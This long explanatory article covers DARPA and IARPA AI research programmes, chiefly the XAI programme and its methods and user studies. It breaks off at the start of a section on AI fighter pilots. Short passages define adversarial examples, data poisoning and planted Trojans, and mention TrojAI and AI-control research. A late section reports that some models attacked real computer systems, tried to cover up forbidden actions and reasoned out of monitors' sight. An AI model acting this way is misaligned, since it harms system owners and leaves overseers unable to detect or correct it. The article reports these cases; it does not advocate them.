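# AI research programmes at DARPA and IARPA

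## What DARPA and IARPA are and how their programmes work

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are US government agencies that pay for research too risky for most other funders. DARPA works for the armed forces, and IARPA works for the intelligence agencies. Their staff pick a hard problem, hire outside teams to work on it for a few years, and measure their progress. DARPA has funded artificial intelligence research since the 1960s, and the two agencies' recent AI programmes range from software that flies fighter jets to methods for finding sabotage inside a trained model.

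### The two agencies

The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, created DARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the department kept the new agency separate from the research arms of the Army, Navy and Air Force so that it could pursue ideas no service had formally requested. DARPA funding helped produce stealth aircraft, GPS and the internet. The agency also funded research on telepathy in the 1970s and a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam. A DARPA director called the elephant a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could examine it.

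DARPA has no laboratories. In 2021 it had a little over 200 government employees, about half of whom managed research done outside the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies carried out 62% of that research by value in fiscal 2020, universities 18%, and federal laboratories and other government bodies 11%.

IARPA dates from 2007 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its founders modelled it on DARPA, according to IARPA's *Our Mission*, and gave it problems that several intelligence agencies share. It runs research and passes the results on, but has no operational role. It is much smaller than DARPA. IARPA's *Our People* counts a little over 100 programme managers in the agency's whole history, roughly the number DARPA employs at any one time.

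IARPA's parent office has been shrinking, from nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 to a planned total of about 1,300 after a reorganisation that August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). IARPA's *Leadership* says Russell Miller, who became the agency's director in December 2025, is leading it through that reorganisation.

IARPA is surprisingly open for an intelligence body. Jason Matheny, a former director, told Defense Daily that the agency avoids classified programmes where it can and looks for unclassified problems that resemble the secret ones. Outsiders can therefore often read the research in detail, but not necessarily learn how the intelligence agencies later use it.

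### One programme from start to finish

A programme begins with an idea from a programme manager, the agency official who designs it, chooses the research teams and can end their funding. Both agencies recruit managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years. About a quarter of DARPA's managers leave each year. The agency regards this as a strength because managers work with more urgency when they know they will soon leave. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say that turnover also causes DARPA to lose knowledge of what it has already tried, and that managers who recruit their own successors tend to draw on the same circle of researchers.

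Programme managers have unusual freedom. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science, a manager generally inherits a programme and follows the rankings of an expert review panel. A DARPA manager can create a programme and need not consult reviewers, though the agency's leadership must agree to start or stop a project.

Babel, an IARPA programme on speech recognition, is an example of what a programme manager sets out to do. Its manager, Mary Harper, wanted computers to learn to transcribe speech in a new language after a week of training or less. Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* describes the recordings the programme used, which were in languages from Cantonese and Pashto to Zulu and Igbo. Some were made on mobile phones in crowded rooms or with microphones in rooms that echo. The goal is typical of both agencies in that it contains a number, which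 makes it clear whether a system has met it.

Once the manager has a goal, they present the plan at a proposers' day, where possible bidders can also look for partners. The agency then issues a broad agency announcement, a public call that sets out the problem and the targets but leaves the method to the bidders. These steps can follow each other quickly. IARPA (2026) presented five AI programmes at a proposers' day in January 2026 and released them in late April.

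The winning bidders, called performers, are universities, companies or laboratories that the agency pays to do the research. Some would never take on ordinary government work because of the paperwork, so since 1989 Congress has allowed DARPA to sign "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the normal procurement rules. IARPA uses them too. Several performers usually work on the same problem at once. Matheny described IARPA's programmes to Defense Daily as tournaments in which the teams share one set of technical goals, and the agency looks for at least a tenfold improvement on the best existing method.

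The manager divides the work into phases and sets the targets before it starts. Each target is a pass-or-fail test, and a team that misses can lose its funding for the next phase. At DARPA the manager may also stop the whole effort and move the money elsewhere. These decisions still involve judgement, because the manager who decides whether a missed target should end the work is also the person who thought the idea was promising.

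That is one reason why the agency pays a separate test and evaluation team, often at a government laboratory, to check the performers' results. The team uses sequestered data, which is test material that performers never see and so cannot tune their systems to. In Babel, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, tested the teams on a surprise language, such as Georgian, which was named only when the test period began so that they could not prepare for it. IARPA lists independent testing among the fixed features of its programmes, along with a length of three to five years.

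The best outcome for a programme is a transition, in which a research result passes to an agency, armed service or company that will use it. An intelligence agency that likes an IARPA result can buy the product from its inventor or build its own version from the published science. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) gives examples from Matheny's time. Aladdin, a tool for searching online video by content, could help analysts find material such as martyrdom videos made by the Islamic State group. Google bought a face recognition tool. Matheny treated such commercial sales as welcome but incidental.

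Otherwise a programme stops. DARPA moves its resources to other priorities, the manager typically leaves, and there may be nobody left to answer questions about the work, according to the archived copy of DARPA's *Our Research*. This makes it hard to judge the agencies from outside. A team can meet every technical target and produce nothing that anyone uses, or an armed service can adopt the result without announcing it. Sometimes the best evidence that a programme worked is a later programme that builds on it. For example, DARPA (2026) reported that an AI system was flying a converted Air Force F-16 and presented the flights as a continuation of an earlier programme on dogfighting.

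### Three waves of AI

DARPA divides the history of AI into three "waves". The first, which its researchers helped to start in the 1960s, consisted of what DARPA (2018) called "handcrafted knowledge". People wrote rules, and the computer applied them to a narrow task. Expert systems, which imitate a specialist by following such rules, were part of the first wave. The second wave is machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to do a task. DARPA (2018) credited it with advances in speech understanding, image recognition and self-driving cars.

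Most second-wave systems of recent years are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and another adjustable number, b, and then applies a simple rule, f, such as "replace anything negative with zero". A unit with inputs x₁ … xₙ and weights w₁ … wₙ therefore outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The last layer gives the answer, such as a score of 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "tank".

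Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. A program usually starts from random weights, feeds the network some examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network also does well on examples that were not in its training data. It contains no list of rules that a person could read and check, so it is hard to say why it gave a particular answer or to notice that someone has interfered with it.

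Attackers can interfere with a model in three main ways. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a normally trained model gets it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign, and placing them requires no access to the training data or the weights. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a pattern, a phrase or some other condition. Poisoning is a common way to plant a Trojan, but an attacker with access to the weights may also edit them directly.

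DARPA hoped that a third wave of AI would overcome some of the second wave's limits. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes systems "capable of acquiring new knowledge through generative contextual and explanatory models", meaning that they would understand the situation they are in and be able to give reasons. To develop such systems, the agency announced AI Next in September 2018, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. The money covered about 50 "new and existing" programmes, according to DARPA's *AI Next*, so part of it went to work that was under way before the campaign. Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, said at the time that 80 of the agency's 250 programmes already involved AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*.

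AI Next was also less of a leap into the third wave than its publicity suggested. Peter Highnam, the deputy director who led it, listed three aims: to make second-wave systems more robust, to apply them to new uses, and to explore the third wave. "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies," he said, according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*. His remark has held up better than the division into waves, because second-wave methods now do much of the reasoning in context that DARPA had reserved for the third wave. The large language models that companies have since released do this, and they are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data.

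AI Forward followed in 2023. DARPA opened it with workshops rather than the announcement of a large funding figure, and asked researchers from universities and companies what it would take to build AI that people can trust in national security work.

### Working with companies that spend more

In the 1960s DARPA could shape the field of AI with its own money, but it no longer can. Its whole budget, $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026 according to DARPA, is far below what the largest AI companies spend on computing alone. DARPA's newest response to this limit is AI Forge, a joint effort with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that deals with AI companies and tests their models. The White House asked for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

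DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues for paying universities to do research that companies are not doing. It says that military and intelligence users need AI that can act faster than people can supervise it, connect securely to old equipment and pass strict certification, but that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. The document names three areas of research: interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (getting a system to carry out human intent reliably, and containing it if it does not) and adversarial robustness (holding up under deliberate attack).

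The argument about neglect is stronger for some of these problems than for others. Stopping an AI agent from carrying secrets between classification levels is plainly a government concern. But an agent's maker would also want to know why it went wrong after a long chain of actions, and the leading companies have their own teams working on interpretability and control. Eight of the companies also met officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on the list of problems.

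AI Forge departs from the usual DARPA method. A governing council picks the winners after a day of pitches, and projects last 12 months instead of several years. Only US universities and military academies can lead projects, and each can submit one entry per round. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, teams are asked to release their results under permissive open-source licences. The programme gives teams access to frontier models and computing power, which few universities could afford.

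By August 2026, AI Forge existed as an organisation but had shown no research. In June, NSF had promised that the forum at its centre, run by a nonprofit, would open that summer. By August the forum had a website, an administrator called Riverside Research, 129 participating institutions and rules for a first round with a cap of $1.5 million per project. The website listed no active projects or published results. In October, DARPA's *AI Forge* still described the forum in the future tense.

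The main AI programmes of the two agencies since 2017 ask quite different things of their performers:

| Programme | Agency | Years | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017–2021 | Can a model explain its decisions so that users know when to trust it? |
| Air Combat Evolution (ACE) | DARPA | announced 2019 | Can AI fly a fighter in a dogfight, and will pilots trust it? |
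| Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) | DARPA | active in 2026 | Can AI pilots handle harder missions in ordinary F-16s? |
| Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) | DARPA | announced 2018 | Can a device exchange signals with the brain without surgery? |
| Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG) | DARPA | announced 2021 | Can an assistant watch people work and talk them through an unfamiliar task? |
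| In the Moment (ITM) | DARPA | announced 2022 | When would people hand an urgent decision to an algorithm? |
| AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) | DARPA | 2023–2025 | Can software find and repair flaws in other software without human help? |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | announced 2019 | Can a defence stop many kinds of deceptive input, including new ones? |
| SABER | DARPA | announced 2025 | How do military AI systems hold up under realistic attack? |
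| TrojAI | IARPA | announced 2019 | Can an inspector tell whether a trained model hides a Trojan? |
| BENGAL | IARPA | announced 2023 | How can analysts detect and limit the flaws of language models? |
| Five Emerging Technology Accelerator programmes | IARPA | released 2026 | Can faster buying get AI to intelligence analysts sooner? |

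## Explainable AI: the XAI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme paid eleven teams to build machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The work ran from May 2017 to 2021, ending a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the systems classified images, answered questions about them or played games. Few people would build the same systems now, but one difficulty the programme ran into remains. People can like an explanation, and trust a machine more because of it, without getting any better at telling when the machine is wrong.

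### The problem and the assumed trade-off

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software picks out suspicious activity in huge collections of video and text. Many of these are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which picks to report. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions and needs to know in advance which ones it can handle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the first programme manager's briefing for bidders, lists questions such users would want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

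Older, rule-based systems could list the steps that led to an answer. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, that list often fell short of what users needed, and the systems broke down on messy real-world problems. Neural networks handle those problems much better but produce no such list.

DARPA based the programme on the assumption that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. A person can follow each step of a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. A deep neural network (one with many layers) usually gives better answers, but nobody can follow its millions of weights in the same way. Gunning's briefing illustrated this with a chart that placed about a dozen methods between "accurate" and "explainable". The chart was labelled "notional", meaning that the positions were illustrative, not measured.

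DARPA wanted XAI to produce a wider choice of methods along the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so that people who needed one could get a little more of the other. The programme did not set out to disprove the trade-off, but by the end it had evidence that the two can rise together. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) say that training a system to explain its answers gives it more to learn from than the answers alone, which can lead it to a better internal representation of the problem. They add that this may not happen in every case, and that nobody had yet worked out when it does.

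### How DARPA organised the work

The eleven development teams followed three broad strategies. Some altered neural networks so that their inner parts were easier to describe, or trained a second network to produce explanations of the first. Others used models with a readable structure, such as lists of rules or diagrams of cause and effect. The rest treated a finished model as a black box and worked out a simpler account of its behaviour from its inputs and outputs.

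The results varied widely. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Rutgers University searched the training data for the few examples that best accounted for a model's answer. The Palo Alto Research Center mapped a simulated drone's flight path and divided it into segments that the system could explain one at a time.

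Users also had to be able to understand the explanations, so each team had to include specialists in human-computer interaction as well as machine learning. The interaction specialists designed the explanation interface, the part of the system that the user sees. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition ran the psychology team, which reviewed existing theories of explanation and advised the other teams on how to test their work. The Naval Research Laboratory was the test and evaluation team.

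DARPA set two test areas, data analysis and autonomous systems, one for each type of user. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. In his briefing, Gunning had forecast $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team. At those rates, eleven teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

### RISE: explaining an image by hiding parts of it

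Many of the teams working on images used saliency maps, which colour each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the model's answer. One of the simplest methods came from Boston University, a member of the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) described how to make a saliency map by hiding random parts of an image and recording how the model's score changes. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even on a model whose weights are secret.

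The method has four steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid, 7 by 7 in the experiments, and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smooth the edges between cells, and shift the whole thing by a random amount. This gives a mask.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which blacks out the areas that are off, and record the model's score for the answer in question, such as "cow".
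4. Repeat this with thousands of masks. Then, for each pixel, average the scores from the masks that left it visible.

As a formula, the importance S of a pixel x is

S(x) ≈ [f(I ⊙ M₁)·M₁(x) + … + f(I ⊙ M_N)·M_N(x)] / (N·p)

Here, I is the image, M₁ to M_N are the N masks, and f(I ⊙ M₁) is the model's score for the image under the first mask. M₁(x) is 1 if that mask shows pixel x and 0 if it hides x, with values in between near the smoothed edges. The number p is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a later survey of such methods, shows that, apart from the smoothing, S(x) is the model's average score when x is visible.

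Suppose an image has only four regions, and four masks each show two of them. With invented scores for "cow":

| Mask | Visible regions | "Cow" score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left, top right | 0.9 |
| 2 | top left, bottom left | 0.8 |
| 3 | top right, bottom right | 0.2 |
| 4 | bottom left, bottom right | 0.1 |

Here N is 4 and p is 0.5, so the formula divides each sum by 2. The top left gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The top right gets (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, the bottom left 0.45 and the bottom right 0.15. The cow is probably in the top left. Most of the top right's 0.55 comes from the one mask it shared with the top left, and four masks are too few to average out such coincidences. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one standard image classifier and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. The method is slow because the model has to run once for every mask, and some of the maps were still noisy.

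The maps could still be useful. ResNet50 had identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few black sheep, a fault that a developer could correct.

A harder problem is telling a good map from a bad one. Researchers had usually compared the map with a box that a person had drawn around the object. But a network might recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, and then a correct map would highlight the road and be marked wrong for going outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two automatic scores instead. The deletion score is the area under a curve of the model's confidence as pixels are removed, starting with those the map ranks as most important. If the map is right, confidence falls early and the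 area is small. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve as pixels are added to a blurred copy of the image, and a larger area is better.

On ResNet50, RISE scored better than LIME and Grad-CAM on both deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where higher is better. Its deletion score was 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, another black-box method, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which uses values from inside the network. The insertion scores were 0.727 for RISE, 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. In a test of whether the most important point on the map fell inside the right object, RISE scored 88.9%, while one method with access to the network's internals scored 90.6%.

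One objection applies to both RISE and its scores. A photograph with black patches looks like nothing in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles normal photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves noted that an oval patch of pixels on a blank background could make a classifier answer "balloon". *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a later variant, RISE+, which tries to correct for this by also estimating how close each masked image is to normal data and taking that into account in the average.

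### Saliency maps that ignore the model

A more damaging criticism came from outside the programme, aimed mainly at a different family of saliency methods. These methods use gradients, which measure how much the model's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the saliency map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the network ought to change completely.

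For a popular method called Guided Backpropagation, the map stayed nearly the same even with every layer randomised. It also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. This is worrying because someone who sees the outline of a bird on the map will naturally conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, when the outline came from the photograph and would have appeared whatever the network had learned.

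Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the networks had not learned to recognise digits. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Some other methods fell in between. Their values changed sign, so that evidence for an answer became evidence against it, but the bird's outline was still visible.

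The criticism does not apply to RISE. Its maps are built entirely from the model's scores, as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out, so randomising the weights ruins both the scores and the map. RISE's developers later confirmed this in an experiment. The criticism also does not apply to all gradient methods. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods that do not modify the gradients all respond to random weights.

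*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends Guided Backpropagation and argues that the result depends on the images used. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different. In a photograph with a single object in the middle, a map of the important pixels may look like a map of the edges. The defence is fair, but it does not help users much, because an analyst with a photograph of one truck still cannot tell from the map whether the network used the truck or the map only shows the truck's edges.

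The randomisation test is also a minimal requirement. A map that passes depends on the model but may still be inaccurate or useless to the person looking at it. RISE is now used mostly as a baseline for other methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, uses it as a control. If a method with access to a network's internals cannot beat RISE, that access has not made its explanations more faithful.

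### Reward decomposition: splitting a decision into named parts

Autonomous systems need a different kind of explanation, because the operator wants to know why the system did one thing and not another. Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning. A program, usually called an agent, tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. From these it learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in a situation s. This value estimates the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. If firing a spacecraft's engine has a value of 26 and doing nothing has a value of −2, the agent fires the engine, but the operator can't tell from these values why firing is better.

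Designers usually build the reward out of several meaningful parts and then add them up before the agent sees them. Researchers at Oregon State University, which led one of the XAI teams, proposed keeping the parts separate. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, set out an early version of the idea. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed it further with DARPA money. The agent learns a separate value Q_c for each type of reward c, and the parts add up to the whole:

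Q(s, a) = Q_crash(s, a) + Q_landing(s, a) + Q_fuel(s, a) + …

To compare two actions, subtract one set of parts from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. For the spacecraft, with invented numbers:

| Part of the value | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −10 | −40 | +30 |
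| Landing bonus | +50 | +40 | +10 |
| Fuel | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Tilt | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 26 | −2 | +28 |

Firing the engine uses fuel and tilts the craft a little, but it makes a crash much less likely, which explains the choice. A game with a dozen reward types would produce a long table, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 12 and the crash penalty alone contributes an advantage of 30, so the explanation can omit the landing bonus. It then adds just enough of the disadvantages to show why those advantages were necessary, in this case fuel.

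The parts are only worth showing if they describe what the agent will actually do, which proved difficult to ensure. When the agent updates its estimates after a move, it has to assume what its next move will be. An earlier method, HRA, updated each part using the next move that was best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead updated every part using the same move, the one with the highest total. Each Q_c(s, a) then shifts towards r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward of type c received for the move, s′ is the new situation, a⁺ is the best overall move there and γ is the discount on later rewards (0.99 in their experiments). They proved that this rule converges on the best behaviour and on the correct value for each part in problems small enough to store every value in a table.

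Otherwise, an agent can fail as the HRA agent did in a small grid game. It reached the square directly below a treasure worth 15 points, then kept walking into the wall until the game ended, collecting neither the treasure nor the gold elsewhere. The breakdown of its values showed that the parts assumed different futures. The "treasure" part included the reward for taking the treasure, which would end the game, while the "gold" part included the reward for going on to collect gold.

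The breakdown was also useful on an agent that worked. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the successful agents hardly took the crash penalty into account, even close to the ground. Small bonuses for speed and position, which the game's designers had added to help learning, determined nearly all of the agents' choices. The researchers also noticed that some HRA agents gave positive values to rewards that could only be negative, and traced this to an interaction with the standard software that adjusts the weights. They probably could not have found this from the totals. However, they were experts inspecting agents they had built, and XAI was supposed to help people who had not built the systems they were trying to understand.

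### Testing explanations on people

Gunning and Aha insisted that an explanation is only as good as its effect on the person who receives it, and that measuring the effect takes experiments with people. The evaluation framework had four main measures:

- **Satisfaction:** does the user find the explanation clear and useful?
- **Mental model:** does the user understand how the system works, well enough to predict what it will do next?
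- **Task performance:** does the user do the job better?
- **Appropriate trust:** does the user rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

The first of these is the easiest to collect and the least informative, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. More trust is better only up to a point, and DARPA met the same problem again when it tried to measure pilots' trust in AI that flies their aircraft. The framework also called for teams to compare four conditions: their system with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

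The Oregon State researchers tested reward decomposition in this way in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). They recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and showed them an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, the agent had to attack one of four objects, and participants predicted which one before watching the move. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the value of each type of reward, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Afterwards, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

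People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005; chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries). The reward bars had a significant effect of their own (p = 0.012), but the saliency maps did not (p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, spotted a flaw in the agent. Its values included large penalties for hitting friendly units, although it avoided hitting them whenever it could, because its training method had estimated those values while it was still making random moves.

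The explanations helped people give a better general account of the agent but did not reliably help them predict its next move, which is what DARPA's operator needed to do. No group's predictions improved over the 14 rounds, and when the agent did something counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. At three points, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and the people with none were the most accurate. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One participant in that group complained that it was "confusing all around" to find the main factor among the maps and bars. The game was very simple, and 14 rounds may have been too few for people to learn to use the explanations.

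A much larger study, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, looked at the analyst's side of the problem. Neither institution was on Gunning and Aha's list of XAI teams. The study started from a weakness in earlier work, in which many studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains itself. The AI in those studies was usually far better at the task than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so it would have made more sense to use the AI without the people.

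Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate and could in principle catch each other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the answer. The explanations came from either the AI or human experts.

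Teams of a human and an AI beat either one alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, one beer review opened with praise but ended negatively, and a reader who saw the highlighted praise could easily stop there. Highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced the problem in a pilot test with 150 people. A version that showed the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve the final results either.

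Other researchers found much the same. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reported an experiment in which people followed an AI's advice more often when it came with explanations, even if their content was random. They may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed an experiment with a design like that of Bansal and colleagues and compared people's decisions with the best they could have made using the same information. People fell well short, mostly because they accepted the AI's advice in the wrong cases.

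Some researchers have replied that the fault lies in how people use explanations. An explanation protects only those who check it, and checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) examined when people make that effort and found that explanations can help when they do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also describes an experiment in which a short lesson on where a model was likely to fail made people less likely to over-rely on it with unfamiliar data. These replies are reasonable, but they change the purpose of an explanation. In XAI, explanations were meant to show people when to trust a system. If people first need training and a strong motive to check, an explanation alone is not enough, and a busy analyst with hundreds of recommendations may have little time to check them.

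### What the programme's leaders concluded

The 2021 retrospective is the fullest account of how XAI ended. Its authors include David Gunning and Matt Turek, who managed the programme in succession, and Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory, who led the evaluation. They counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 1,900 were supervised by a researcher, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example through online job sites.

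Gunning and colleagues regard these studies as one of the programme's main achievements because they brought computer scientists and psychologists together to run careful experiments. The best teams combined both kinds of expertise. The retrospective also highlights a Berkeley finding that people trusted a system more when they could give it advice as well as hear its reasons. The programme left behind the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of its code, papers and lessons. One team's tool for inspecting tampered training data was used on data from IARPA's TrojAI programme.

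Other parts of the plan did not work out. The psychology team was supposed to turn its theories into a computational model that could predict how good an explanation would be, but this proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also planned for all the teams to finish by working on common test problems, but it chose a wider range of problems instead. In the final year, the evaluators scored how well each team had designed its user studies. This change probably led to better experiments, but it also made it hard to tell which of the eleven approaches worked best, which is a loss for an agency that likes to run its programmes as contests with measurable targets.

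The paper also concluded that no one solution works for all users, because they need different explanations. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient, and no AI system could yet make that adjustment by itself. The field had no standard, easy-to-use measures of whether an explanation had worked.

### Explaining large models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have changed the problem of explainability because they can write a fluent explanation of anything, including their own answers, but the text may leave out much of what produced the answer. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the model developer Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, calls it a surprising fact about these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

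For several years the most ambitious response was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network into understandable components and work out how they produce its behaviour. It aims to explain much more than a saliency map, which only shows which parts of the input mattered. Two of the leading groups have now moved away from seeking a complete account. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical safety problems on which it could measure progress.

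Anthropic followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, was now concentrating more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and this may be getting less dependable because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic has also had to investigate cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and a model's written output may not show investigators what led it to act.

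Newer tools are designed to turn a network's internal activity into words. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal numbers into readable text. The Jacobian lens identifies the concepts active in a network's middle layers by measuring how small changes there would affect its later output, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the internal activity into clusters and discarding those that gave poor readings. Their version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

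Most of these explanations are for a model's developers rather than the analysts or operators XAI was intended for. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

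## AI fighter pilots: from Air Combat Evolution to AIR

In 2019 DARPA announced Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to build AI that could fly a fighter jet in a dogfight and to find out whether pilots would trust it. A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. ACE's agents started in a simulator and were flying a real jet by the end of 2022. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme is now trying to extend this work to fights at much longer range.

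### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

Dogfights are no longer the main kind of air combat, because better sensors and missiles have gradually moved most fighting beyond visual range, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). DARPA still chose the dogfight because it is a hard test of trust. Earlier military automation handled predictable jobs for which engineers could write rules, such as pulling a jet up before it hits the ground, whereas a dogfight is dangerous and changes from second to second. Pilots also have to master close-range manoeuvres before harder missions, so DARPA started its agents in the same place.

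In DARPA's plan, the AI would do the flying and the pilot would act as a "battle manager" who directs several other aircraft. This helps only if the pilot can stop watching the AI, because checking it constantly leaves no attention for anything else. But a pilot who never checks may miss a fatal mistake. In the programme's announcement, quoted in Defense One (2019), DARPA therefore promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust.

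### Training an agent in simulation

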